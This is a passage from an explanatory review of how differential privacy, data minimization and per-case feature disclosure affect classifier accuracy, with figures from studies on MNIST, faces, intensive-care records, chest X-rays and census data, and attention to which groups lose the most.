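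In one of these tasks, each record is a string of 1,000 bits, which we can think of as a patient's answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Patients of the same kind share about 170 answers, and the other 830 or so are random. The classifier has to identify a new patient's kind. With only one example of a kind, it is impossible to tell which answers are shared. The best strategy is to compare the new patient with the whole earlier record, so the model has to store most of that record, including the random answers.

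Brown and colleagues prove that on such tasks, any model close to the best possible accuracy must contain information about its training records in proportion to their total length. Differential privacy at ε = 8, ignoring δ, limits that information to about 20 bits per record on average, however long the records are. When records are long, therefore, no differentially private procedure can come close to the best accuracy, even with an ε far too large to offer useful protection.

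They also tested whether an attacker could extract the details. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on 500 such records without DP, and both correctly classified at least 94% of new cases from kinds with one training example. The attacker knew the target record's label and could only query the finished model. One attack on the logistic regression recovered every bit of the one-off records it targeted, and a different attack on the neural network recovered about 98% of the bits. The network had stored almost 90% of the details early in training, when it still misclassified nearly all new cases of those kinds. Stopping training at that point would therefore have ruined its accuracy on those cases without keeping the records private.

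The researchers designed these records so that those of one kind give no information about another. They acknowledge that this is a big simplification for images and language, though they expect a weaker result to hold without it. With more data, a learner has less need to store details, because it can compare several examples of a kind to find the answers they share. A learner that started with information about how the kinds differ would not need the training records, and pretraining on public data may provide some of that information. The proof covers only learners that use the data almost perfectly, so a hospital that can accept lower accuracy may still be able to train privately.

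### How little noise is too little?

The results so far apply to any private method, but Ertan and van Dijk (2026) study DP-SGD specifically. In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, they ask how small the noise multiplier σ can be before the privacy guarantee becomes weak. They consider one pass through shuffled training data, divided into *M* updates, with each record used in exactly one update.

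Their attacker sees every noisy update and knows everyone else's contribution to it. After subtracting those contributions, the attacker has *M* values. If the target was not in the data, all of them are pure noise. If the target was in the data, one of them is shifted by 1/σ, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The largest of *M* random draws from a standard bell curve is on average at most √(2 ln *M*), so a bigger shift tends to stand out. The attacker only has to look at the largest value. To prevent this, σ has to be at least

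$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2 \ln M}}$$

This minimum is 0.27 for 1,000 updates and 0.19 for a million, so a thousand times more updates lowers it by less than a third. If σ is below the minimum for 1,000 updates, the attacker can limit the sum of two error rates, the share of non-members wrongly flagged and the share of members missed, to about 55%. Guessing always gives a total of 100%. Ertan and van Dijk prove a similar result, with a somewhat smaller leak, for the random sampling that most privacy accountants assume.

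They then trained classifiers with σ set at the minimum. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, after 25 passes over the training data.

| Data | Batch size | σ | Without clipping or noise | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% |
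| AG News | 128 | 0.27 | 91.4% | 82.6% |

Ertan and van Dijk conclude that even the minimum noise seriously reduces accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 the accuracy loss shrinks from 39 points to 6 as the batch grows. Although σ rises, the noise in the average gradient is about 20 times smaller with a batch of 4,096 than with one of 128. They also chose most of their training settings without noise and kept the same settings when they added it. De and colleagues adapted their settings to the noise and reached about 80% accuracy with a batch of 4,096 and a σ of about 3.

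That σ is nearly seven times the minimum, which is 0.45 for about 12 updates per pass. The best ImageNet run by Sander and colleagues had about 39 updates per pass, so its minimum was 0.37, and its σ of 2.5 was also nearly seven times the minimum. Both runs needed far more noise than a single pass would because they made hundreds of passes.

Runs that report ε ≤ 8 should always use more noise than the new bound requires. When Ertan and van Dijk calculated the privacy budget for CIFAR-10 with a batch of 128 and σ at the bound's minimum, ε was at least 19.5 after one pass and 219 after 25. The bound matters more to someone who hopes a huge dataset will make noise unnecessary, because even with 5.8 billion examples in batches of 256, σ would have to be at least 0.17.

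The proof also assumes an unusually powerful attacker, who sees the updates and knows every other person's contribution. A participant in federated learning might see the updates, but someone who downloads a finished model does not, and hardly anyone would know everyone else's contribution. The proof further assumes that the target's gradient is as long as clipping allows. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to these standard worst-case assumptions, not to DP-SGD itself. A weaker definition of privacy might allow less noise, but the guarantee would then depend on what an attacker can see and know.

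### The conditions for a steep loss

At ε = 1, Feldman's examples imply an unavoidable loss of about 3 to 6 points, compared with the 38 points that De and colleagues lost on CIFAR-10 without pretraining. At ε = 8, the accuracy ceiling on one-off examples is almost 100%, so the long-tail argument implies almost no unavoidable loss. Some of the remaining measured loss may also be unavoidable, because each proof covers only one cause and the examples are simplified. Private training on ImageNet without outside data has hardly improved since 2022, which suggests that the remaining loss is at least hard to remove.

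The proofs and the measurements agree better on when the loss is steep. Both the formula for convex problems and the ceiling for rare cases depend on ε and the amount of data mainly through their product. The loss is therefore steep when a strict privacy budget is combined with a small dataset, as with the breast ultrasound images. It can be just as steep for a rare condition in a large dataset, where the overall accuracy may hide it.

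More classes make this worse, because the model's starting guess is less likely to be right. With 100 classes instead of ten, the ceiling on accuracy for a one-off at ε = 1 falls from 27% to under 3% if the model could otherwise only guess at random. Training millions of weights from random values adds to the loss, as do small batches. The loss is steepest when no related public data or pretrained model is available, since the model then has to learn everything from the private records, including how to recognise its rarest cases.

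## Who loses the most accuracy?

The same average loss of accuracy can mean a moderate loss for everyone, or a small loss for most people and a large one for a few. Differential privacy can produce the second pattern. The largest losses tend to fall on groups with few training records or with cases that are hard to classify, although better training methods have narrowed the gap between groups.

### How clipping and noise affect a small group

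In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but kept only 500 training images of the digit 8, compared with about 6,000 of each other digit. Without DP, the network recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s in new images. With DP at ε = 6.23 and δ = 10⁻⁶, it still recognised 98% of the 2s but only 77% of the 8s.

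In ordinary training, long gradients partly make up for a rare class's small numbers. The network soon learns the common digits, so their gradients shrink while its errors on the 8s are still large. Early in training, the average gradient had a length of 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for the common digits. An average batch of 256 images contained about 2.3 images of an 8 and 28 of each other digit. Multiplying the number of images by the gradient length gives the 8s a total pull on the weights of about 28, at least a third of the pull of any other digit.

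Clipping every gradient to length 1 removes this advantage. The gradients of the 8s can then add up to a length of at most 2.3, about a twelfth of the 28 possible for another digit. The noise is the same for every class, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in any one direction. That is about a third of the maximum for the 8s, but only 3% of the maximum for another digit.

Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered accuracy on the 8s to 93%, but together they lowered it to 77%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that large, unclipped gradients can outweigh the noise, and that clipped gradients without noise can still adjust the weights that other digits do not use. After 60 passes through the data with both clipping and noise, the average gradient for the 8s still had a length of 110 before clipping, compared with 11 for the common digits. The network had much left to learn about the 8s, but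 more training did not close the gap and used more of the privacy budget.

With only 50 images of the digit 8, the network could not learn to recognize it at any ε below 10. Developers often compensate for a rare class by showing the network its examples more often or giving them more weight. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that neither remedy can simply be added to DP-SGD, because both would give a record more influence than the privacy calculation assumes.

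### Faces, tweets and hospital records

The same researchers found similar differences in other data. They trained a network to classify faces by gender, using 29,500 images of people with lighter skin and 500 of people with darker skin. DP lowered accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. In a second test, classifying faces by age, they compared accuracy across 72 combinations of age, gender and skin colour. The groups with the lowest accuracy without DP tended to lose the most.

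The researchers also trained models to classify tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. At ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99, the private models were almost perfect on the standard American English tweets but much worse than the unprotected model on the African-American English ones. To speed up training, however, the researchers had marked about 90% of the tweets with an emoji that indicated both the dialect and the right answer. The test therefore shows that DP can stop a model from learning a rare signal, but not how well a private model would classify unaltered tweets.

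Group size only partly explains which groups lose the most accuracy. In a test on wildlife photographs at ε = 4.67, the smaller classes generally lost the most, but the network recognised reptiles well with or without DP despite having relatively few pictures of them.

Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020), in *Chasing Your Long Tails*, looked for such differences in health care. They used records of 21,877 intensive-care stays, about 1,700 of them by Black patients, to predict death, a stay of more than three days, and the need for a drug that raises blood pressure. The table shows their results with logistic regression at δ = 10⁻⁵. A positive lead means the model had a higher AUROC for white patients than for Black patients.

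| Prediction | ε | AUROC without DP | AUROC with DP | White patients' lead without DP | White patients' lead with DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 3.54 | 82 | 60 | 4 points | −2 points |
| Stay over three days | 3.54 | 69 | 60 | −0.3 points | 0.1 points |
| Drug needed | 0.94 | 90 | 77 | −0.7 points | 0.2 points |

The gaps between groups did not widen, but mainly because the models became much worse for everyone. On a set of 112,120 chest X-rays, differential privacy at ε = 0.84 lowered the average AUROC from 84% to 49%, about the level of random guessing, and the gap between men and women shrank from 1.4 points to 0.4.

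The X-ray result is probably due more to the training than to DP. The AUROC was still only 51% with much less noise, at an ε of about 174,000, which provides no protection. The researchers used batches of only 64 images, and later studies have trained far better private X-ray models at ε = 1.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also estimated which training patients helped the model that predicted deaths. Adding DP changed the most helpful group for predictions about Black patients from other Black patients to white patients. When patients were grouped by outcome, it changed the most helpful group from those who had died to those who had survived. The estimates varied widely from patient to patient, so they illustrate how DP shifts influence towards the majority but do not measure how much harm this does.

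### Can better training close the gap?

Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* that DP does not have to widen accuracy gaps between groups. At ε = 8, their pretrained X-ray network scored only 0.7 AUROC points lower on CheXpert and 1.6 points lower on MIMIC-CXR than the same network without DP.

They then grouped the MIMIC-CXR patients by age, sex, race and insurance, and by some combinations of these. For each group, they measured the gap between its AUROC and the AUROC for all patients, averaged over 20 training runs. These gaps were about the same with DP at ε = 8 as without it. Results for small groups varied more, but DP did not make them systematically worse.

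When the researchers grouped patients by age or insurance, the largest gap between a group and the whole population was smaller with DP than without it, but it was larger when they grouped patients by race or sex. The largest gaps also grew as they lowered ε from 8 to 0.5.

Berrada and colleagues think the wide gaps in earlier studies, such as about 12 points in the face test, came from low overall accuracy. They checked this on CIFAR-10 without pretraining. A private network with 81% accuracy was much worse at recognising cats, its weakest class, than an unprotected network with 93% accuracy. But when they stopped training the unprotected network early, at about 80% accuracy, it did about as poorly on its weakest class as the private network did. Networks seem to learn the hardest classes last, and DP prevents them from reaching that stage of training.

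This explains the gap but does not remove it, because a hospital that did not use DP would have no reason to stop training early. CIFAR-10 also has the same number of images in each class, so the comparison does not cover rare groups.

The experiment did show that such gaps are hard to measure. Accuracy for a given class varied a lot across 50 private runs with the same settings, because a network that labels too many animals as dogs will miss more cats. In some runs, the network found only about 45% of the cats. Someone who trains a single private model could mistake this variation for a consistent bias against one class. Averaging the weights over many training steps made the results more stable.

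The favourable X-ray results depended on batches of 4,096 images, a carefully chosen noise multiplier, averaged weights and a good pretrained network that works without batch normalisation. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had used batches of 256 or fewer. Berrada and colleagues add that a group may need a minimum size before its results match those of an unprotected model, and that developers should check their own application.

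They also compared only AUROC. A hospital must choose a cut-off score above which it treats a patient as ill, and the same cut-off can miss more sick people in one group than in another even if the AUROCs are similar. Earlier studies of X-ray models trained without privacy protection found more missed diagnoses among Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and those with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes.

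Rachel Cummings and colleagues proved in 2019 that a differentially private procedure with δ = 0 cannot guarantee finding exactly the same share of true cases in two groups unless its classifiers are useless. When δ = 0, any model the procedure might produce from one dataset must also be possible after one record changes and, by repeating such changes, from every other dataset. The model would therefore have to be exactly fair on all possible data, which only a useless classifier can be. Approximate fairness is still possible, so the theorem matters less in practice than the measured gaps.

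### Sex and age in chest X-rays

*Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller et al., 2024) tested differential privacy on 193,311 chest X-rays from a German hospital. The table shows AUROC by age.

| Age | Share of training images | Without DP | ε = 7.89 | ε = 1.06 | ε = 0.29 | Loss at ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 3% | 91.6 | 89.7 | 87.7 | 86.5 | 5.2 |
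| 30 to 59 | 28% | 91.0 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 85.2 | 5.8 |
| 60 to 69 | 24% | 89.7 | 87.3 | 85.0 | 83.0 | 6.7 |
| 70 to 79 | 32% | 88.7 | 86.3 | 83.7 | 81.7 | 7.1 |
| 80 and over | 14% | 88.2 | 85.5 | 83.0 | 81.3 | 6.9 |

The smallest group, patients under 30, had the best results and lost the least. Women contributed a third of the images but also lost slightly less than men at ε = 0.29 (6.2 points against 6.8). In this study, a group's loss seems to depend more on how hard its X-rays are to classify than on how many there are. The study concludes that DP mostly did not increase discrimination by age, sex or other illnesses, but that difficult diagnoses and subgroups showed signs of larger losses. At the strictest privacy budget, the gap between the youngest and oldest patients grew from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

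Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also measured results by sex and by three age bands in their 2026 comparison of starting points for private training. One of their five datasets comes from the same German hospital, so the two studies are not fully independent. The table gives averages over the five datasets. The worst group is the sex or age band with the lowest AUROC.

| Starting point | Average loss at ε ≤ 1 | Worst group's loss at ε ≤ 1 | Age gap without DP | Age gap at ε ≤ 1 | Worst group's AUROC at ε ≤ 1 |
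|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 11.8 | 11.4 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 49.8 |
| ImageNet | 17.8 | 17.7 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 61.3 |
| DINOv3 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 66.3 |
| Chest X-rays | 5.1 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 78.2 |
| Chest X-rays, with DP | 7.3 | 9.3 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 69.7 |

Patients aged 70 and over were usually the worst group. With three of the five starting points, the worst group lost 0.8 to 3.1 points more than the average. The gap between the sexes was at most 1.9 points.

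The model trained from random weights has the narrowest age gap in the table, but only because it does no better than chance for anyone. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the worst group's AUROC together with the gap. Pretraining on chest X-rays gives the highest worst-group AUROC, almost 17 points above ImageNet pretraining. The study could not compare patients by race because its image lists did not include race.

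### The people with most to lose from an attack

Knolle and colleagues scored membership attacks separately for each patient, then compared the 1% of records that were easiest to attack with the whole dataset. In the emergency-department data, patients with Medicaid were more than twice as common among these records as in the dataset overall. Black patients were 31% more common, and patients with cancer 18% more common.

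Some differences were much larger, as in a set of mammograms where images with findings that suggested cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed records. The model was trained to assess breast density and never received the tumour findings. These images probably stood out because most mammograms in the set show healthy breasts. Across the datasets, small groups tended to be over-represented, but the link with group size was only weak to moderate, so other differences between patients must matter too.

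An unusual record tends to change a model more than a typical one does, which makes it easier for an attacker to detect. Clipping limits this influence, but the long-tail argument implies that accuracy on rare cases partly depends on it. The groups that most need DP may therefore also lose the most accuracy from it. In a diagnostic classifier, the less accurate diagnoses go to new patients who resemble the past patients DP protects.

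The evidence for this double burden comes from separate studies, and the burden does not apply equally to every group. Berrada and colleagues' X-ray tests used data from the same Boston hospital as the emergency records. In those tests, the largest gap between racial groups grew under DP, but the largest gap between insurance groups shrank. Medicaid patients might therefore gain a lot of protection without falling further behind.

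A developer could reduce the accuracy loss by giving unusual patients weaker protection. Suriyakumar and colleagues reject this because it would expose minority patients who already have reason to distrust medical institutions. They suggest calculating each person's privacy loss separately, which might allow less clipping for some records.

Knolle and colleagues found that DP made attacks less successful for all patients. But at ε = 1, attacks on some patients still did better than the per-record guarantee allows, because those patients had contributed several records. Full protection would require a per-patient guarantee, which needs more noise at the same ε and could reduce accuracy further.

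### Can input restriction have the same effect?

Withholding information can also hurt one group more than another, but this happens because the missing information matters more to predictions for that group. Suppose a classifier uses a blood test and a patient's family history. For 900 out of 1,000 patients, it is right 91% of the time with both and 90% with the blood test alone. For the other 100, it is right 90% of the time with both but only 70% with the blood test alone. Withholding family history lowers overall accuracy by 2.9 points, but the smaller group loses 20 points and the larger group only one.

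When a classifier is denied a fact, a group's loss depends on how much its predictions rely on that fact, so a large group could lose the most. More training data would not fix this unless the remaining facts could stand in for the missing one. The warfarin models described earlier are a likely example. Without genetic information, a model would have to recommend doses that suit typical patients, and patients with uncommon variants would probably get the largest errors.

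Withholding a fact can also prevent mistakes. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that some medical risk scores use a patient's ethnicity, and that doctors now question this, for instance when estimating kidney function. If the adjustment for ethnicity is wrong, removing it could improve care for the group whose scores it changes. But if the same test result does mean different things in different groups, a model that cannot distinguish the groups will tend to fit the majority's pattern.

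## How much accuracy is lost when a model receives fewer facts about a person?

Removing most of the personal details from a classifier's input often lowers its accuracy only slightly. In several tests on tables of personal records, accuracy fell by two points or less. But the details whose removal lowers accuracy least are often ones that an attacker can guess from the rest, so withholding them protects little.

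An organisation can collect fewer facts by dropping a feature (such as income) for everyone, coarsening it into bands, or asking each person only for the facts their case requires. Dropping a feature is the same as coarsening it into a single band containing every possible answer. The first two methods work on a paper form, but the third needs a computer or an interviewer because later questions depend on earlier answers.

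Some models need fewer facts about a person to make a prediction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, points out that a decision tree uses only the features on one path from its first question to an answer. Linear models and most neural networks use every feature for every prediction.

### Asking everyone for less detail

Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020), in *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models*, coarsen the inputs of a model that already exists, without retraining it:

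1. Run the model on a set of full records and note its predictions.
2. Train a decision tree to reproduce those predictions. The tree's cut-off points, such as "over 40", become the edges of the bands.
3. Replace each person's details with those of a typical person from the same branch of the tree, so that the old model can still read them.
4. Check how many of the model's predictions stay the same.
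5. If more stay the same than necessary, cut back the tree so that bands merge. If too few do, restore full detail to one feature at a time, starting with the one where coarsening hides least for the accuracy it costs.

They tried this on four datasets. The table gives the accuracy of a small neural network with full detail.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
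| Adult | Income | 12 | 84.6% |
| Nursery | Ranking of nursery-school applications | 8 | 98.6% |
| General Social Survey | How happy a person's marriage is | 8 | 67.5% |
| Loan | Status of a loan | 43 | 93.5% |

Goldsteen and colleagues measured the share of predictions that stayed the same after coarsening. If 2% of predictions change, accuracy can fall by at most two percentage points, and it falls by less if some of those predictions were already wrong.

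The method worked best on the General Social Survey. The network made the same predictions without marital status and with general happiness reduced to two groups. Marital status was probably useless because only married people have a marriage to rate. When the researchers let 2% of predictions change, they could also reduce race to two groups, work status to five and age to 54 ranges. The number of children and the answer about X-rated films, perhaps the most private item, stayed in full detail. The method worked least well on the Loan data, where most features are numbers.

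Coarsening also made people harder to pick out. The 2,446 people in a test set had 2,085 different combinations of answers with full detail, 2,054 with the bands that changed no predictions, and only 222 with the bands that changed 2% of them. Goldsteen and colleagues report that the risk of disclosure fell from 0.788 to 0.047. Their formula amounts to dividing the number of combinations by the number of people, which would give 0.85 and 0.09, but the fall is large either way. Such a large fall is surprising for data that still has 54 age ranges, and the paper does not explain it.

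Their own score for lost detail, which runs from 0 (full detail) to 1 (none), was only 0.19 with the 2% bands, compared with 0.17 for the bands that barely reduced the risk. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2023) argue in *From Principle to Practice* that such scores are a poor guide to privacy. Suppose a medical measurement has four levels, and patients at levels 1 and 2 need medication. Grouping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 gets the same score as grouping 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, but only the first grouping reveals who needs medication.

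Staab and colleagues built a decision tree that accounts for privacy as well as accuracy. It groups people who share the same label but differ in their personal details, and the boundaries of those groups set the bands into which answers are merged. They tested it on US census data, where the task was to predict whether a person has a job. The method reduced the 196 possible answers across 16 features to 34, and the classifier's error rose by only one percentage point. The classifier did not need ten of the features, including race and ancestry. Everyone aged 20 to 63 went into a single band, and 24 levels of education became about five.

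They also trained an attacker to guess the original details from the coarse record. It got 77% of them right on average, compared with 72.5% for always guessing the most common answer. For sex, it was right 52% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss.

Even a coarse record can single someone out. With slightly different settings and 33 possible answers, 44 of 223,531 people had a unique combination. *Private Vulnerability Testing for User Oversharing* (2026) proposes a system that lets people check whether the facts they have disclosed put them in a very small group, without showing those facts to whoever runs the check. Changing the bands later creates another risk, because someone who obtains two versions of a record, one with the age band 20–39 and one with 30–49, can conclude that the person is in their thirties.

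### Asking each person only what their case needs

*Data Minimization at Inference Time* (Tran and Fioretto, 2023) starts from a model trained on every feature. Some of a new person's features are public, meaning the organisation already has them, and the rest are sensitive. The aim is for the person to disclose only as many sensitive features as are needed to work out what the model would have decided with all of them.

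They call a set of disclosed features *R* a core feature set if, for some label *y*,

$$\Pr\left(f(x_R, X_U) = y\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here *f* is the model, *x*<sub>R</sub> is the disclosed values, and *X*<sub>U</sub> is the undisclosed values, which the method treats as random. The public features are always included. The failure probability δ is the chance that the undisclosed facts would have changed the decision. This δ is unrelated to the δ in differential privacy. At δ = 0, no possible values of the undisclosed facts would change the decision.

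In their example, a lender scores applicants on three features, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1:

$$\text{score} = 1.0 \times \text{job} - 0.5 \times \text{location} + 0.5 \times \text{income}$$

The lender approves the loan if the score is at least 0. It already knows the applicant's job, while location and income are sensitive.

One applicant has a job value of 1.0. Location and income together can change the score by at most 1 in either direction, so the score must be between 0 and 2. The lender can approve the loan without asking for either.

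Another applicant has a job value of −0.9, so the score could be anywhere from −1.9 to 0.1. A refusal is likely but not certain. The applicant discloses a location of 1.0, which brings the known part of the score to −1.4. Whatever the applicant's income, the final score must now be between −1.9 and −0.9, so the lender refuses the loan without learning the income.

With more features, the order of the questions matters. The method picks them one at a time:

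1. Estimate the likely values of the undisclosed features from the disclosed ones, using averages and correlations in the training data.
2. For each question it could ask next, simulate the answers that the person might give, and calculate how uncertain the decision would still be after each one.
3. Ask the question that leaves the least uncertainty on average.
4. Check whether the disclosed features now form a core feature set. If they do, stop and give the decision. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

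The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the model would approve with probability *p*, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

The entropy of a decision is 1 bit when both outcomes are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. Take an applicant with a job value of 0, and suppose that location and income are each equally likely to be anywhere in their range. Both outcomes are then equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. Asking about either location or income would lower it to 0.72 bits on average, so it does not matter which one the lender asks about. Now suppose that people with this job always have an income of 0. Asking about income would leave the entropy at 1 bit, while asking about location would settle the decision, so the lender should ask about location.

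For a linear model like this one, the stopping test at δ = 0 adds up the weights of the undisclosed features, ignoring minus signs. The program stops if the known part of the score is further from zero than that total, because no undisclosed value can then change the decision. For a larger δ, the program estimates the probability of each decision from a bell curve and stops when one probability reaches 1 − δ. Neural networks have no quick exact test, so the program fills in the missing values at random 100,000 times and stops if the decision is always the same. This method could miss a rare exception.

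Suppose the three features in the loan example are independent and evenly spread. At δ = 0, half of the applicants have to disclose one sensitive fact and half have to disclose both, so 75% of the sensitive facts are disclosed and no decision changes. Raising δ to 0.1 lets about 45% of applicants disclose nothing and reduces the share of sensitive facts disclosed to about 45%, but roughly 2% of decisions then differ from those the model would make with all three features.

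### How much did people have to disclose?

Tran and Fioretto tested the method on six datasets with between 9 and 40 features. The tasks included predicting income, loan defaults, car insurance claims and fetal health. In the main tests, they chose between two and five features at random, treated those as sensitive and the rest as public, and averaged the results over 100 random selections.

| Model | δ | Sensitive features disclosed | Reported loss of accuracy |
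|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0 | At most 50% | None |
| Logistic regression | 0.1 | As little as 5% | At most 0.002% |
| Neural network | 0 | From under 50% down to 10% | Minimal |
| Neural network | Up to 0.1 | As little as 5% | At most 0.005% |

The reported losses of 0.002% and 0.005% are probably fractions mislabeled as percentages, and should read 0.2% and 0.5%, because 0.002% of a test set with a few thousand people is less than one person. The paper's appendix gives a larger maximum loss of 2% for neural networks, which is still small given how much less information people disclose.

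Tran and Fioretto found that people may need to report as little as 10% of their sensitive features, though they summarise this as 10% of people's information. The model also received all of the public features. If 5 out of 16 features are sensitive and people disclose 10% of those, the model still gets 11.5 features per person on average, or 72% of the full record. Tests with a larger number of sensitive features showed similar trends, but someone who regards nearly everything on a form as private cannot count on disclosing only a tenth of it.

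Lopsided data can also make disclosure look unnecessary. If a model rejects 95% of applicants, a program can predict its answer with δ = 0.1 before anyone discloses anything. The few applicants whom the model would have accepted are then rejected, although overall accuracy hardly changes. Coarsening has the same problem. On some of the datasets that Goldsteen and colleagues used, always giving the most common answer matched up to 80% of the model's predictions.

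Researchers had studied how to choose questions case by case, which they call active feature acquisition, long before this, mainly to save money on medical tests and other measurements. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) explains why this method can match the accuracy of a fixed form with far fewer facts per person. If one fact determines which of ten others is relevant, a fixed form has to collect all 11, while an adaptive form needs only two.

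The newer methods aim for the best accuracy within a limit on total penalties, rather than trying to reproduce the full model's decision for each person. Each fact can have its own penalty, as in the test framework *AFABench* (2025). A hospital could therefore set a high penalty for using an HIV result and a low one for using height, whereas Tran and Fioretto count all sensitive features equally. In *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher*, Meng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a program to imitate a "teacher" that can see every answer and the correct label during training. On medical diagnosis and the AFABench tasks, the program achieved 90% of the possible gain in accuracy with less than a quarter of the total penalty. For example, if a full record raised accuracy from 70% to 90%, the program would reach 88%.

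### Can an attacker work out the missing facts?

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* that removing data does not necessarily protect people, because anyone who knows how features usually correlate can often infer what was removed. They studied training data, but the argument also applies to the records of new patients or customers.

Researchers began by deleting as much as they could from each person's record without making the trained model much less accurate. On data from a bank's telemarketing campaign, they could delete all but 18.75% of the entries with a 2% drop in accuracy, and all but 6.25% with a 5% drop. The deleted entries differed from person to person, and the choice of which to delete was fairly arbitrary. When the researchers deleted 75% of the entries in five separate runs, no two runs shared more than about a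 quarter of their remaining entries.

The researchers then attacked the reduced data. In one test, they deleted half of the pixels from images of handwritten digits and still restored much of each image using statistics from other images. In another, an attacker who already had everyone's full record tried to match each one to its reduced version. With only about 20% of the digit data left, the attacker still nearly always picked the right match. Dropping whole features did little to prevent matching on either dataset, because a few detailed features can be enough to identify someone.

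An attacker who already has the full records is unusually well informed and has less to gain from a match. Some successful reconstruction is also not a leak. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that people can guess some traits from population frequencies alone, so a fair test should count only what the disclosed data adds. In the job-prediction test by Staab and colleagues, the disclosed data added 4.5 percentage points.

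That result differs from the one for the digit images because a feature can be unnecessary for two reasons. It may be irrelevant to the task, as race was in the job data. Withholding it then doesn't reduce accuracy, and it protects people as long as the remaining features don't reveal it. Or the feature may be relevant but redundant, because other features carry the same information. Suppose a diagnosis depends entirely on one yes-or-no trait. The hospital withholds that trait, but another column matches it for 95% of patients. The classifier can still be 95% accurate using that column, but an attacker can also use it to infer the trait for 95% of patients.

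Organisations can protect privacy better if they consider it when choosing which features to delete. Ganesh and colleagues modified their method to favour deleting features with many distinct values, which are the most useful for identifying people. On the digit images, this cut the attacker's matching score by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. A similar change, which favoured deleting features that correlate strongly with others, made reconstruction somewhat harder.

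### Somebody has to provide the full data first

An organisation cannot tell which facts are unnecessary until it has seen some complete records. Goldsteen and colleagues need full records to find their bands, and Tran and Fioretto need them to estimate how features relate. In their 2025 survey, Staab and colleagues note that ordinary feature selection assumes access to all the raw data, so it does not protect the people whose records are used to select the features.

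The group that provides full details can be small, however. In the 2023 tests on job data, Staab and colleagues got almost the same results when they used only 3% of the records in full detail to choose the bands. An organisation could guard that sample closely, delete it afterwards, and ask everyone else for bands only. If the training data is private, Tran and Fioretto suggest calculating the averages and correlations with differential privacy. Input restriction can also help differential privacy, since private training works better without irrelevant features.

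In Tran and Fioretto's method, each question depends only on what the organisation already knows, so the organisation learns nothing extra from the choice of question. But someone who sees the questions and not the answers can learn a lot. For the loan applicant with a job value of −0.9, the lender asks for the location first, and needs to ask about income only if the location is −0.8 or lower. A bystander who knows the applicant's job and sees the lender ask about income can therefore tell that the location is in the lowest tenth of its range.

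If a person's phone looks at all the facts and picks the smallest set to send, its choice can reveal something about the facts it withholds. For example, if the phone sends income whenever income is enough to settle the decision, and sends location only when it isn't, a lender that receives location can infer something about the person's income.

### When is the loss steep?

Withholding a fact reduces accuracy most when the prediction depends heavily on that fact and no other data can replace it. In the diagnosis example, suppose that half of the patients have the withheld trait and no other column predicts it. Neither the attacker nor the classifier can then do better than guessing, so the classifier's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Genetic information in the warfarin models described earlier is a realistic case.

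Averages can hide such cases. Because Tran and Fioretto chose the sensitive features at random, many of their tests probably protected facts that hardly mattered to the decision. The private facts on real forms may matter more. For example, income is useful to a lender and a diagnosis is useful to an insurer, and both are private.

The trade-off between accuracy and privacy can also change sharply at a certain level of detail. When Staab and colleagues coarsened the job data by different amounts, they could reduce the classifier's error to about 20% while the attacker learned almost nothing. Reducing the error further required much more detailed answers, and the attacker's guesses improved quickly. In a similar test on income, the attacker could infer little about a person's place of birth until the classifier's error was down to about 18%. An organisation that plots this curve for its own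 data can choose a level of detail just below the point where the attacker's guesses start to improve quickly.

Deciding case by case which facts to ask for can avoid most of the loss in accuracy even when an important fact is sensitive, because many decisions are clear without it. But people with borderline cases then have to disclose the most. In the loan example at δ = 0, an applicant with a job value near 0 almost always has to reveal both location and income, while one with a value near 1 or −1 rarely has to reveal both.

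## What does it cost to blur, redact or add noise to an input?

Blurring or covering the faces in ordinary photographs lowers a classifier's accuracy at recognising things other than faces by less than one percentage point on average. Local differential privacy, which adds noise to a person's data before anyone else receives it, lowers accuracy far more. At ε = 1, an input with many features keeps so little information that a classifier may do barely better than chance.

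An organisation can leave a private field off a form, but in a photograph or a doctor's note the private details are mixed in with the rest. The organisation has to either find and hide those details or add noise to the whole input.

### Hiding faces in photographs

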